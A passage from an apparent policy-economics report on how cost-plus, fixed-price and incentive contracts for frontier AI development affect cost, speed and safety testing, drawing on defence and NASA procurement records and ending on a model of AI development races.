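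Firms also keep more staff than they need. By Williamson's rule, a firm hires until the last person costs it as much as they are worth to it, now and in the future. If the sponsor pays the whole salary, the firm's own cost is close to zero, so it gains by keeping engineers who have little to do today but might help win the next contract. For the same reason, it does work in-house that a specialist supplier could do more cheaply. An AI laboratory might charge spare researchers to a government project while keeping them ready for its next commercial model.

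Government officials can also contribute to gold-plating. Military officials care more about defence than about saving money, and they may support a refinement paid for from someone else's budget. In an AI project, the sponsor's technical staff might be as keen as the laboratory to raise a benchmark score that is already good enough.

Williamson did not think stronger profit incentives would cure this. Between 1961 and 1965 the Pentagon cut cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts from 38 per cent to 9.5 per cent of its awards, and claimed to save at least 10 cents on every dollar it moved away from them. Williamson noticed that the claimed saving was almost exactly 10 per cent three years in a row, and that the Pentagon had not explained how it arrived at the figure. He suspected that firms had simply negotiated higher cost targets. If a job will cost $1,000m, but the parties set the target at $1,100m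 and split any saving equally, the contractor appears to save $100m and earns an extra $50m for ordinary work.

His preferred remedy was to divide large programmes into technically separate parts, which would reduce the uncertainty in each contract. A sponsor could divide data-centre construction or chip purchases this way, but probably not the training of a single model.

### What a fixed price saves, and what it may cost

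Suppose the contractor can save e million dollars by managing the work more tightly, at a private effort cost of e²/200. The sponsor doesn't repay this cost, which stands for managers' time and the unpleasantness of saying no. The contractor keeps a share s of the saving, so it maximises

s·e − e²/200

and chooses e = 100s. Under a flat fee it saves nothing. Under a firm fixed price it saves $100m at an effort cost of $50m, a net gain of $50m. At a sharing ratio of 0.5 it saves $50m at an effort cost of $12.5m, for a net gain of $37.5m. Half the power therefore produces three-quarters of the gain, because the contractor makes the easiest savings first.

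The sponsor does not necessarily receive these gains. The example is a simple version of Laffont and Tirole's procurement model, as set out in Garrett's *Payoff Implications of Incentive Contracting* (2020). In that model, only the firm knows its "innate cost", which is what the job would cost if the firm made no effort to save. Suppose this is equally likely to be $900m or $1,100m. A sponsor that reimburses costs pays $1,000m on average, excluding the fee. To be sure that even the expensive firm will accept a fixed price, the sponsor has to offer $1,050m, which covers that firm's $1,000m of spending and $50m of effort. The sponsor then pays $50m more on average, even though the work is more efficient.

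A sponsor can do better with a carefully designed incentive contract. Garrett shows that if innate costs are spread evenly over a range, such a contract gives the sponsor at least half of the efficiency gain. But even a well-designed contract may allow some waste. In *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, Bougheas and Worrall (2001) study firms that inflate their costs to collect more reimbursement. They find that a regulator should tolerate some padding by high-cost firms because this reduces what it has to pay low-cost ones.

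The sponsor must also weigh the $50m gain against any safety work that the fixed price deters. Suppose a laboratory would run a $50m round of tests under a flat fee but drop it under a fixed price. Dropping the tests saves another $50m, so the fixed price is better for the sponsor only if the tests are worth less than $100m to it. If the tests reduce the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm by one in a thousand, they are worth exactly $100m.

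The answer therefore depends heavily on how bad an accident could be and how much the tests would help. It also depends on how much waste there is to remove. If the contractor could save $1 billion at an effort cost of $500m, the tests would have to be worth more than $550m to justify a flat fee. The laboratory also might not run the tests even when the sponsor pays for them. If a flat fee leads to testing only one time in four, V has to exceed $250m in the original example.

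A contract can also make the laboratory pay only part of an overrun. If the laboratory drops tests gradually as the sharing ratio rises, and all the tests together are worth $125m, the best ratio is 0.25. It falls to zero once they are worth $150m. So for some values of the tests, a flat fee is better than a fixed price, but having the laboratory pay a small share of the overrun is better than either.

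### Charging for risk

A contractor that bears its own overruns also has to bear bad luck, and it will charge for doing so. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the resulting trade-off in 1980: a higher sharing ratio gives the contractor more reason to save but exposes it to more risk. Let σ be the standard deviation of costs that the contractor cannot control, and r its aversion to risk. Adding the cost of risk to the example, and leaving safety aside, gives a net gain of

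100s − 50s² − ½rσ²s²

which is largest at

s = 100 / (100 + rσ²)

The table takes r as 0.01 per million dollars.

| Unpredictable variation in cost (σ) | Charge for risk at s = 1 | Best sharing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | $12.5m | 0.8 |
| $100m | $50m | 0.5 |
| $300m | $450m | 0.1 |

In the middle row, the charge for risk cancels the whole gain from a fixed price. A laboratory with rich and patient investors would charge less for risk. If r were 0.001, the best ratio in the bottom row would be about 0.53.

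In this example, the best sharing ratio never reaches zero. A contractor that bears 1 per cent of its costs saves $1m, while the effort and risk together cost it about $0.05m even in the bottom row. McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, reach the same conclusion for firms competing for a government contract. In their model, the best contract is never cost-plus, may be fixed-price and usually lies in between. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument against a pure flat fee. But the model weighs cost control against risk and competition among bidders, and leaves out quality that the sponsor can't measure. If even a small sharing ratio makes a laboratory cut valuable tests, the loss can exceed the saving, and the best ratio may be zero.

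Some of the cost of a frontier training programme is fairly easy to predict. A run on 50,000 chips for 90 days uses 108 million chip-hours, which at an illustrative $2 each would cost $216m. It is much harder to predict how many smaller experiments the laboratory will need first, whether the run will fail partway, or how much repair and retesting will follow if the model behaves dangerously. Laboratories do not usually publish both their budgets and their final spending, so an outside official would struggle to estimate σ. A sponsor could reasonably fix the price of a planned run on a proven design while reimbursing the research before it and the safety work after it.

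A project's size adds to the risk. Williamson points out that a firm with many small projects can offset losses on some against gains on others, while a firm with one huge project cannot. Besser warns that firms may refuse to bid when they cannot calculate the risk. This matters most when only a few firms can do the job, as in frontier AI.

The cost of changing a fixed-price contract partway can also be large. In their highway study, Bajari and colleagues estimated it at about 10 per cent of the winning bid on average, much more than the distortions from firms' private information and local market power. If the same share applied to a $1,000m AI contract, the cost would be $100m, twice the net gain from a fixed price in the example, though this is only an extrapolation from road building.

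### When a rival state is close behind

In peacetime procurement, waste mostly costs money. A government competing with another state can raise more money quickly, but it cannot quickly get more advanced chips, electricity or experienced researchers. Suppose a contractor spends a fifth of its computing power on refinements the sponsor doesn't need. A training run that should have taken 100 days then takes 125. If the rival is 90 days behind, the waste uses up more than a quarter of the lead.

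The sponsor could have spent those 25 days on testing. Slack and safety work use up the same lead, so supporters of low-powered contracts have as much reason to worry about slack as supporters of speed do. Hoarding researchers causes a similar loss, because they cannot help an allied laboratory or a government test team.

But a sponsor in a hurry should not necessarily choose a fixed price. In the 1999 version of their theory, Bajari and Tadelis found that cost-plus contracts become more attractive when finishing early is more valuable. Having to renegotiate hurts a sponsor most when it is in a hurry. The sponsor could instead keep the flat fee and ration the scarce resources directly, by giving the contractor a set number of chip-hours and requiring it to justify any more. That would limit how many chip-hours the contractor used, but would not ensure that it used them well.

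### Slack or safety margin

Some apparent slack may be useful. A laboratory might keep a tenth of its chips free, have a second team repeat important tests, or leave three empty weeks before a release. These measures look wasteful until a model does something unexpected and the staff need spare capacity to investigate without stopping other work. Slack is cost or time that a contractor could have saved without loss to the sponsor. Nobody can tell from a record without disasters whether a precaution against rare events is slack.

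Evidence from American nuclear power suggests that much apparent margin is slack. About half of US reactors passed from utilities with cost-based prices to independent producers selling at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales and found that safety improved at the sold ones. Generation also rose, by 10 percentage points according to earlier research by Davis and Wolfram, which Hausman cites. Her explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so owners had reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

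*Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety* (2019) corrects problems in the data and methods and finds that the improvement in safety was much smaller, and statistically insignificant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Even so, strong incentives increased output without a visible loss of safety, which counts against the case for low-powered contracts.

Hausman gives reasons not to carry the result too far. Researchers cannot directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Owners have limited liability, so they would not pay for all the harm they caused. Her explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and she warns that an owner expecting to close a plant soon might skip repairs. Applying her findings to AI is an inference, and the parallel is weakest where time is short, because extra testing usually delays a model's release, whereas good maintenance keeps a reactor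 running.

A sponsor could still partly test whether spare capacity protects anyone. It could ask the laboratory to say in advance what each reserve is for and what event would trigger its use, then request an urgent investigation without warning. If the reserve team was busy with a commercial product, the sponsor would have been paying for slack. This test would show whether the reserve was available but not whether it was large enough.

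Cost-plus contracts may make such checks easier. Besser notes that officials who must verify costs talk to the contractor often and can spot problems early, while a fixed price encourages a more distant relationship. He cites a comparative study by Mossadeghian Golestani and Zwanenberg in which teams on cost-plus contracts reported more collaboration and better performance than teams on fixed prices.

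### Paying for the contractor's own computing

Computing is one of the largest costs of frontier AI, and a laboratory may buy it from its own data centres or an affiliate's. The sponsor then has to decide what to count as the cost of a chip-hour, given that the buyer and seller belong to the same group. Suppose running a chip for an hour costs $1.50 and outside customers pay $2.50. If the project uses 400 million chip-hours and the sponsor pays the market rate, the contractor's group earns $400m on computing, compared with a flat fee of perhaps $70m. Every 10 per cent of extra use earns it another $40m, so the group has a strong reason to run more experiments than the work requires, even though the contract looks low-powered.

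Repaying only the actual cost removes that margin, but the parties can still disagree about what the cost is. If $1,000m of chips last three years, they cost about $333m a year; if they last six, they cost about $167m. A sponsor that uses half the chips would owe about $167m or $83m a year, depending on how long the chips are expected to last, which the contractor knows more about than the sponsor.

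Firms can also profit from waste when their products share overhead costs, as Rogerson (1992) found for defence firms in *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*. These firms typically divided overheads among products in proportion to direct labour. In his example, a firm that wastes $100 of labour on a defence product receives an extra $150 from the government, because the wasted labour also moves $50 of overhead from its commercial product to the defence one. Using data from four aerospace companies, he estimated that an extra dollar of direct labour on a well-funded contract without competitors brought in between $1.20 and $1.44.

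The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 million chip-hours for the sponsor and 100 million for its customers, and divides $300m of fixed data-centre costs by use. Each side bears $150m. The laboratory then runs another 100 million chip-hours of pointless work for the sponsor on idle chips, spending $20m on electricity. The sponsor's share of the fixed costs rises to $200m, so it repays $70m more in total, including the electricity. The laboratory gains $50m even though its fee stays flat. A contract with a sharing ratio of zero can therefore reward waste if the contractor also has commercial customers. A fixed price would not necessarily prevent this, because Rogerson's effect also arises when officials set the price from honest forecasts of cost.

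Ordinary audits would not catch slack or gold-plating because, as Rogerson observes, auditors are fairly good at checking whether a firm spent the money but fairly poor at checking whether it needed to. Computing is easier to trace than factory overheads, since a data centre can log which job used which chip. The sponsor could therefore require separate charges for each job, which fits one of Rogerson's remedies, charging more costs directly to each product. Logs would not settle how to divide the cost of a shared training run, or show whether an experiment was worth running.

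Commercial suppliers may also refuse to open their books. The National Interest's *Rethinking Profit Policy In Defense Acquisition* argues that demanding cost data from them is unfair and discourages innovative companies from working with the Pentagon. Lofgren's *Pricing Innovation* argues that tracking labour and materials suits an assembly line, but that competition should set the price of software and data. This argument is stronger for a finished model than for computing, which many firms rent out by the hour. A sponsor could compare the contractor's computing charges with those rental prices, although few outside suppliers may have a cluster large enough for a frontier training run.

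The sponsor could avoid the pricing problem by buying or renting the chips itself and lending them to the contractor. The contractor's group would then earn no margin on the chips and could not use them to shift its overheads. But because the chips would be free to the contractor, it would have even less reason to use them sparingly. The sponsor would therefore need its own technical staff to judge which experiments to refuse.

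## What cost-plus and fixed-price development contracts have delivered

If repaying costs encourages waste, cost-plus development contracts should have a worse record than fixed-price ones. Researchers have compared the two since the 1960s, mostly on American weapons programmes. They usually measure cost growth, the difference between the cost the parties expected and the actual cost. This is an imperfect sign of waste, because a contractor with a generous target can waste money without exceeding it, and an efficient contractor may far exceed a target that was impossibly low. Researchers have paid less attention to delay, and much less to whether the finished product was safe and well made.

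### Cost and time across many programmes

Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, wrote detailed histories of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial product developments. On average, the weapons cost about 3.2 times their original estimates to develop and took about a third longer than planned. Programmes with longer delays also tended to have larger cost overruns. R. Bruce Williamson (not the author of the 1967 study) cites a later estimate of 0.57 for the correlation between the two. So even a sponsor that cares mainly about time can't ignore cost overruns. But twelve programmes are far too few to separate the effect of the contract from other causes of overruns and delays.

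The Pentagon's first annual report on its own acquisition performance, published in 2013, used a much larger sample of 433 development contracts and 440 early-production contracts for major weapons between 1970 and 2011. It found no statistical link between the broad type of contract, cost-plus or fixed-price, and growth in cost or schedule. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said the two types had turned out more alike than he expected, according to DefenceTalk. He also said that fixed prices would not guarantee control of costs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Releases First Annual Report on Defense Acquisition* (2013).

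The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reached much the same conclusion from a smaller and newer group of 21 weapons programmes. GAO's *Cost-Type Contracts* (2020) found no clear relationship between contract type and results on cost or schedule. The better programmes had gained knowledge of the design early, for example by completing a preliminary design review before starting system development, or by releasing at least 90 per cent of their drawings by the critical design review. A laboratory training a new frontier model has no equivalent of a finished set of drawings, so its results would probably resemble those of the worse programmes under any contract.

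Wang and San Miguel (2011), in *Unintended Consequences of Advocating Use of Fixed-Price Contracts in Defense Acquisition Practice*, make a similar point in arguing against the Obama administration's preference for fixed prices. They start from GAO's finding that about 70 per cent of 96 major programmes had overrun in 2008, by a total of more than $295 billion. Critics blamed cost-plus contracts, but Wang and San Miguel cite a study by the Defense Business Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which put more weight on poor risk assessment, unrealistic estimates and changing requirements. They don't test their argument statistically, but it fits the numbers from 2013.

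### Risky work gets cost-plus terms

A finding of no difference in overruns between contract types is hard to interpret because officials do not assign contract types at random. Brown (2016), in *Impact of Product Characteristics and Market Conditions on Contract Type*, examined Pentagon contracting from 2004 to 2008 using a theory that predicts cost reimbursement for products that are hard to specify and produce and that have few buyers and sellers. Those products are also the most likely to overrun, so comparing raw overruns mixes the effect of the contract with the effect of the product.

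The Pentagon's second report, *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2014* (2014), shows how large the distortion can be. Among 166 major contracts since 2000, median cost growth, weighted by spending, was 14 per cent on fixed-price contracts and 33 per cent on the rest. This gap is not clear evidence for fixed prices, because fixed-price contracts were used mostly in production, where cost growth was 11 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in development. They made up 73 per cent of production spending but only 10 per cent of development spending.

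A rough calculation shows what the uneven spread could do on its own. Suppose the Pentagon spent equal amounts on development and production, and that contract type made no difference at either stage. About 12 per cent of the fixed-price money would then have gone to development, and expected growth would be

0.12 × 41% + 0.88 × 11% ≈ 15%

About 77 per cent of the other money would have gone to development, giving

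0.77 × 41% + 0.23 × 11% ≈ 34%

These nearly match the reported figures. Medians do not combine this simply, and the equal split is an assumption, but the stage of the work could plausibly explain the whole gap.

A troubled cost-plus programme such as the Space Launch System therefore doesn't prove what cost-plus contracts do. Evidence on fixed-price contracts needs the same caution. If officials give fixed prices to their safest projects, and those projects show no advantage after statistical adjustment for risk, fixed prices may have no effect, or remaining differences in risk may be hiding a benefit.

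### Does a larger share of the overrun help?

The 2014 report then argued that cost-plus versus fixed-price was the wrong comparison. It separated out formula incentive contracts (cost-plus-incentive-fee and fixed-price incentive), which usually have a sharing ratio between 0 and 1. The table gives median cost growth, with the number of contracts in brackets.

| Stage | Fixed fee, award fee and similar | Formula incentive | Firm fixed price |
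|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 27% (44) | 14% (33) | 39% (6) |
| Early production | 143% (4) | −2% (28) | −0.3% (11) |
| Full production | none | 25% (2) | −4% (38) |

In development, the stage closest to building a new AI model, costs grew about half as much under the formula contracts as under the fixed-fee and award-fee contracts, and the price the government paid grew by 9 per cent rather than 21 per cent. The six firm-fixed-price contracts had the most growth on both measures, but six contracts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

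These figures are the most uncomfortable in the procurement record for supporters of low-powered contracts, because they suggest that a contractor with a moderate stake in its costs controls them better than one with little or none. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015* (2015) recorded a push to use more formula contracts as a result. GAO's *Fixed-Price-Incentive Contracts* reported that by 2019 fixed-price incentive contracts accounted for almost half of the $65 billion committed to major programmes that year, but that the department had not assessed whether they helped control costs and keep programmes on schedule.

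The table makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The first column combines flat fees with award fees and cost-sharing, so it does not show the effect of flat fees alone. Officials may also have chosen formula contracts for the development projects whose costs they could predict best. The table also doesn't measure quality, so some of the savings could have come from work that nobody checked.

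An earlier test measures the effect of the incentive more directly. If contractors try harder when they bear more of an overrun, cost growth should fall as the sharing ratio rises. Arnold, McNicol and Fasana (2009), in *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?*, reviewed five studies relevant to this prediction.

The first study, from 1966, compared 93 cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts with 43 fixed-price incentive contracts. Cost growth was 6.3 percentage points lower on the incentive contracts, and subtracting their higher fees left a net advantage of 3.5 points. A 1968 study of 1,007 Air Force contracts found a net advantage of 2.1 points for fixed-price incentive contracts. Neither study found lower cost growth on contracts with higher sharing ratios. A third, covering 53 Army contracts, found that the ratio affected savings but not overruns. Only the most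 recent, a 2001 study of 26 contracts, clearly found the expected link between higher ratios and lower cost growth. Arnold and colleagues list the remaining study, by GAO in 1987, in one place as finding no relationship and in another as finding one.

Incentive contracts generally came in closer to target, but the strength of the incentive often didn't matter, which is odd if the incentive was what kept costs near target. Arnold and colleagues offer two other explanations. Officials may have correctly given incentive contracts to the predictable projects. Or, as Williamson had already suspected in 1967, contractors facing more risk may have negotiated higher targets, which would reduce cost growth without saving the government anything.

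Arnold and colleagues also assembled new data, including some on flat fees alone. In one set of 294 contracts, the 31 cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts cost about 3 per cent more than budgeted for the work done, and the 72 firm-fixed-price contracts about 14 per cent more. However, officials had reset the budget on roughly four-fifths of both kinds, which hides much of the growth. In a second set, eight cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts grew by an average of 4 per cent, but Arnold and colleagues thought eight too few to rely on. I don't think these numbers show that flat fees control costs well.

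Arnold and colleagues concluded that only deliberate experiments by contracting officials could show whether incentives reduce costs as well as cost growth. A sponsor with three or four AI contractors will never have enough contracts to run such an experiment.

Across 81 development contracts in the 2014 report, nearly all begun since 2000, the contractor's final profit margin did not depend on growth in cost, price or schedule. Nor did it differ significantly by contract type. Whatever the contracts stipulated, the government was not systematically paying less for bad performance. Some of the high-powered contracts in these studies may have been fairly low-powered in practice, so the comparisons between contract types may partly be between contracts that differed in name more than in incentives.

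A fixed-price contract can also fail to fix the price when the work changes. The Pentagon cites the Expeditionary Combat Support System, a logistics software project that the Air Force cancelled. Its fixed-price arrangements had become almost indistinguishable from cost-plus. Software requirements are easy to revise, and those for a frontier model would be easier still.

### Getting an honest forecast

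Wang and San Miguel accept that cost-plus contracts invite abuse, and they propose a way to reduce it. The contractor forecasts its own cost, T, and the forecast determines both its target fee and its sharing ratio:

profit = N/T + (N/T²)(T − C)

The government chooses the constant N, and C is the actual cost. A contractor that forecasts a low cost gets a large target fee but bears a large share of any overrun, while one that forecasts a high cost gets a small fee and keeps a small share of any saving.

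Suppose a laboratory thinks a project is equally likely to cost $500m, $1,000m or $1,500m, and the sponsor sets N so that a $1,000m forecast earns a $70m fee. The laboratory then faces these choices.

| Forecast | Target fee | Sharing ratio | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | $140m | 0.28 | $0 |
| $1,000m | $70m | 0.07 | $70m |
| $1,500m | $47m | 0.03 | $62m |

The laboratory does best by forecasting its true expected cost of $1,000m. The sharing ratio is then only 0.07, so the contract is almost as low-powered as a flat fee. If the laboratory planned $50m less testing from the start and honestly forecast $950m, it would expect to earn $73.7m. It would gain less than $4m by cutting the tests, compared with $50m under a firm fixed price.

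This would help prevent the deliberately low estimates that make cost-plus projects look cheap at the outset, but only if the contractor cares only about its expected profit on this contract. A laboratory that expected to sell the resulting model elsewhere might still forecast $500m and accept a contract on which it expected to make nothing.

### The Space Launch System

The statistics don't measure quality, so most of the evidence on it has to come from individual programmes. The Space Launch System is the large rocket that NASA ordered for its return to the Moon. Boeing builds the core stage on a cost-plus contract with award and incentive fees, so the case is a good test of reimbursing costs but not of paying a pure flat fee. In 2022 Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, called cost-plus contracts a "plague" on the agency, in an article that Lofgren (2022) cites.

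NASA's inspector general reported in 2018 that Boeing would spend at least $8.9 billion on its contract for rocket stages through 2021, about twice the planned amount, and mainly blamed Boeing's poor performance. A 2023 report on the boosters and engines, which other companies build, found that costs had grown about $6 billion beyond the original projections. This time the inspector general partly blamed cost-plus pricing and thought NASA should have considered fixed prices for some of the work. NASA had also underestimated how hard it would be to adapt engines and boosters from the Space Shuttle.

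Congress wanted the rocket ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. That flight succeeded, so the programme did produce a working rocket.

The inspector general's most relevant findings concern workmanship. In August 2024 the office examined Block 1B, a more powerful version of the rocket with a new upper stage. Pentagon inspectors at Boeing's New Orleans factory had issued 71 requests to correct quality problems between September 2021 and September 2023, a high number for that point in a rocket's development. The inspector general attributed the problems largely to a shortage of trained and experienced workers and to weaknesses in Boeing's quality system. The office expected the upper stage to cost nearly $2.8 billion by 2028, up from a 2017 estimate of $962m.

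NASA would have repaid most of the cost of training those workers, so Boeing had little to gain by spending less on it. The quality problems arose anyway, which counts against any claim that repaying costs is enough to secure careful work. This is consistent with Holmström and Milgrom's theory, in which weak incentives only remove a reason to neglect quality. The inspector general wanted NASA to impose financial penalties, but NASA declined.

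### Commercial Crew

In September 2014 NASA bought a very different product, flights to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, at fixed prices. It awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to finish developing their capsules and fly crews. NASA would pay both companies as they completed milestones, and both hoped to fly people in 2017.

SpaceX flew its first crew in May 2020 and has carried astronauts regularly since. Boeing flew its first in June 2024, about seven years late, and has lost roughly $2 billion on its capsule, Starliner. Both companies had the same form of contract, so the form can't explain why one succeeded and the other struggled. Both were also late, even though they were paid on delivery.

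The fixed price shielded NASA from most of Boeing's overrun. But NASA's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287.2m above the fixed price, largely because it feared a gap in flights to the space station. A sponsor that needs the product urgently may find it hard to hold a contractor to the agreed price.

Starliner's safety record is more relevant to the worry about AI. On its first flight without a crew, in December 2019, a software error left its clock wrong and it never reached the space station. Engineers then found a second error that might have destroyed the capsule during its return. Boeing had tested the software in separate pieces instead of simulating the whole flight from launch to docking. A company manager denied that cost was the reason. He may well be right, but theory would predict such an omission from a contractor that pays for its own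 testing and is paid for reaching milestones.

SpaceX worked under the same incentives and also had a serious fault, but discovered it on the ground. One of its capsules exploded during a test in April 2019, before any astronaut had flown in one, and the company redesigned the faulty system.

Starliner's first crewed flight, in 2024, suffered helium leaks, and several thrusters failed as it approached the space station. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and its two astronauts, who had expected to stay about a week, came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA published its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualifying the hardware for flight, poor leadership and a breakdown in culture, and did not single out the fixed-price contract.

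NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also criticised the agency itself, saying it had let its wish for two working suppliers influence engineering and operational decisions. A different contract with Boeing would not obviously have prevented this failure by the sponsor. A government that depended on two or three AI laboratories might feel similar pressure to excuse a weak one, although this is an inference from spaceflight.

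### The A-12 and the KC-46

Fixed-price development has a longer and worse history in military aircraft. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, lists the C-5 transport and the F-111 fighter-bomber among the expensive failures and calls the A-12 a disaster. It says Congress restricted fixed-price development in 1988 and relaxed the restriction in 2006. The A-12 can't have prompted the restriction, because its development contract also dates from 1988 and the programme collapsed later.

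McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, under a fixed-price incentive contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The aircraft grew too heavy, costs rose well past the ceiling, and the first flight slipped. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the program in January 1991, saying that nobody could tell him how much more it would cost. No A-12 ever flew, so its quality in service is unknown.

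People disagreed about the cause. A Navy inquiry blamed government and company managers for optimistic forecasts, and described a culture that discouraged bad news. The companies said the Navy had withheld what it knew about stealth technology from earlier secret programmes. Critics of fixed-price development blamed the contract for making firms promise a price for something nobody yet knew how to build. The contract produced no working aircraft, and the parties fought over its cancellation in court for more than two decades, until the companies settled in 2014 by providing $400m in aircraft and services.

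The KC-46 refuelling tanker is a less extreme case, because Boeing based it on an existing airliner, the 767. According to *Wary or Weary of Fixed Price Contracts* (2024), in the trade magazine JED, the contract began at $4.6 billion and overran by more than $7 billion. Boeing absorbed most of the overrun. Besser says the losses arose because Boeing underestimated the development challenges and the contract placed too much of the risk on the company.

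The contract protected the Air Force better on price than on schedule. Boeing had promised 18 tankers by August 2017 but delivered the first in January 2019. Two months later the Air Force suspended deliveries after finding loose tools and debris inside finished aircraft. The cameras that crews use to guide the refuelling boom had a more persistent defect, and Boeing agreed to replace the system at its own expense. The replacement is years late, and a contractor has little financial reason to hurry a repair when it loses money on every part of the work.

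The boom was too stiff to refuel some slower aircraft, such as the A-10. The Air Force paid for the redesign because Boeing had met the specification. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays if it fails to meet the specification, but the sponsor pays if the specification is wrong. This matters for AI because a laboratory's model could pass every safety test in the contract and still have a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

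Losses like these also affect whether firms bid for later contracts. Besser recounts that Boeing's finance chief said the company did not intend to sign new fixed-price development contracts, and that the leadership of L3Harris, another defence firm, said the industry was increasingly unwilling to bid on them. Northrop Grumman has also reported losses of more than a billion dollars on fixed-price work. In 2021 a Senate committee acknowledged that fixed prices "may not be suitable for all acquisitions" (quoted by the law firm Fox Rothschild, 2026).

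### Which cases resemble frontier AI

Applying this evidence to AI requires inference, and no programme closely matches a frontier laboratory. Commercial Crew is the closest match on the supply side. It had few qualified companies, private investment and, at least for SpaceX, a business beyond the government contract. But NASA could define what it was buying much better than a sponsor of a new frontier model can. The capsule had to carry a crew to a station whose position and docking ports were known, and return them safely.

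The A-12 is a closer parallel on that point. The Navy and its contractors fixed a price before they understood the technology. The most likely AI equivalent is a contract that promises a certain level of capability by a certain date, using a training method nobody has tried at that scale. The parallel weakens if the laboratory can abandon a failed approach and try another within weeks, because an aircraft maker with an overweight airframe has fewer alternatives.

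The KC-46 program resembles a smaller AI job, such as adapting an existing commercial model for intelligence analysts. Its history suggests that even an adaptation can go badly when the customer's needs differ from those of the original buyers. A fixed price is still easier to defend for an adaptation than for a new model.

The Space Launch System resembles frontier AI mainly in the difficulty of switching contractors. NASA could not easily take the core stage to another company, and a sponsor might be just as dependent on a laboratory that held the weights of a half-trained model. The comparison is otherwise weak, because the rocket had only one real customer, its design relied heavily on older hardware, and its builders faced little commercial competition. A laboratory with rivals and paying users has reasons to control its costs that Boeing's rocket division lacked, so a low-powered AI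 contract might produce less slack than the rocket's did.

Weapons firms can also earn a reward outside the development contract, by winning the production contract that follows. In the Pentagon's 2014 data, the median profit margin was 7 per cent in development and 13 per cent in production. Arnold and colleagues argue that firms therefore put performance ahead of cost and schedule, since performance wins the production work. For an AI laboratory, the outside reward is the commercial market, where performance means capability more than safety. The weapons record therefore already includes contractors with strong outside reasons to build something impressive, and the choice between cost-plus and fixed-price contracts made little difference to average results on cost or time.

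The record is least useful to an AI sponsor on quality. The large studies did not compare quality by contract type, and serious defects occurred in the cases under both cost-plus and fixed-price contracts. The NASA and Air Force cases show what happened when sponsors found defects that inspectors could see, such as a loose tool in a tanker or a bad part in a rocket factory. They offer little guidance on safety work that leaves no physical trace.

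## Whether a sponsor racing a rival state undoes a weak-incentive contract

A flat fee removes the contractor's financial reason to hurry, but the sponsor still has its own reasons. A government that thinks a rival state is about to overtake it wants its new model early, and it can press for speed outside the fee clause. If the pressure is strong enough, a laboratory on a flat fee might cut its testing as readily as one with a bonus for speed. The sponsor would then have accepted some slack from the contractor without gaining any safety.

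### Pressure without a bonus

The simplest way for a sponsor to press a contractor is to set a deadline. A contractor that misses one under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract keeps its fee, but its managers still have to explain the delay to officials who may control its other government work. The government can also order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under ordinary federal contracts, a firm that objects must usually keep working and seek compensation later. A laboratory might therefore have to carry out an order it thought was dangerous while disputing it.

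Award fees let officials mark a contractor down for being slow without writing speed into any formula. The prospect of renewal can be an even stronger incentive. Suppose a laboratory earns a flat fee of $70m a year and hopes for a five-year follow-on contract on the same terms, worth $350m. If two extra months of testing would cut its chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, the delay would cost it $105m in expected fees, more than a year's fee. The contract's written terms would be low-powered, but the laboratory's future income would depend heavily on speed.

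A sponsor may not need to threaten one laboratory if another is more compliant. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in March 2026 that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

Officials who care strongly about results may still be willing to sign a low-powered contract. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, 2013) models a legislature that gives an official a fixed budget to hire a firm. The official values the firm's output plus k times any leftover money, which she can spend on her own aims. If k is 0, she cares only about output and has little use for strong cost incentives. If k is 1, she values savings as much as output, so strong incentives appeal to her. The legislature expects this and keeps her budget tight, which leads her to weaken the incentives.

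Khalil and colleagues had agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency in mind. Extending their model to AI suggests that one cannot tell what a sponsor wants from a weak incentive fee. An official who cared only about beating a rival state could offer a flat fee and then use every other available means to get a more capable model sooner.

### When a small lead means less safety

How hard a sponsor presses its contractor should depend on how close its rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety offsets a unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

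A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity, e, runs from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI then works with probability s. The second team will therefore try to overtake if

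s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can afford to be only as safe as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. Any safer, and the second team would cut corners and win.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
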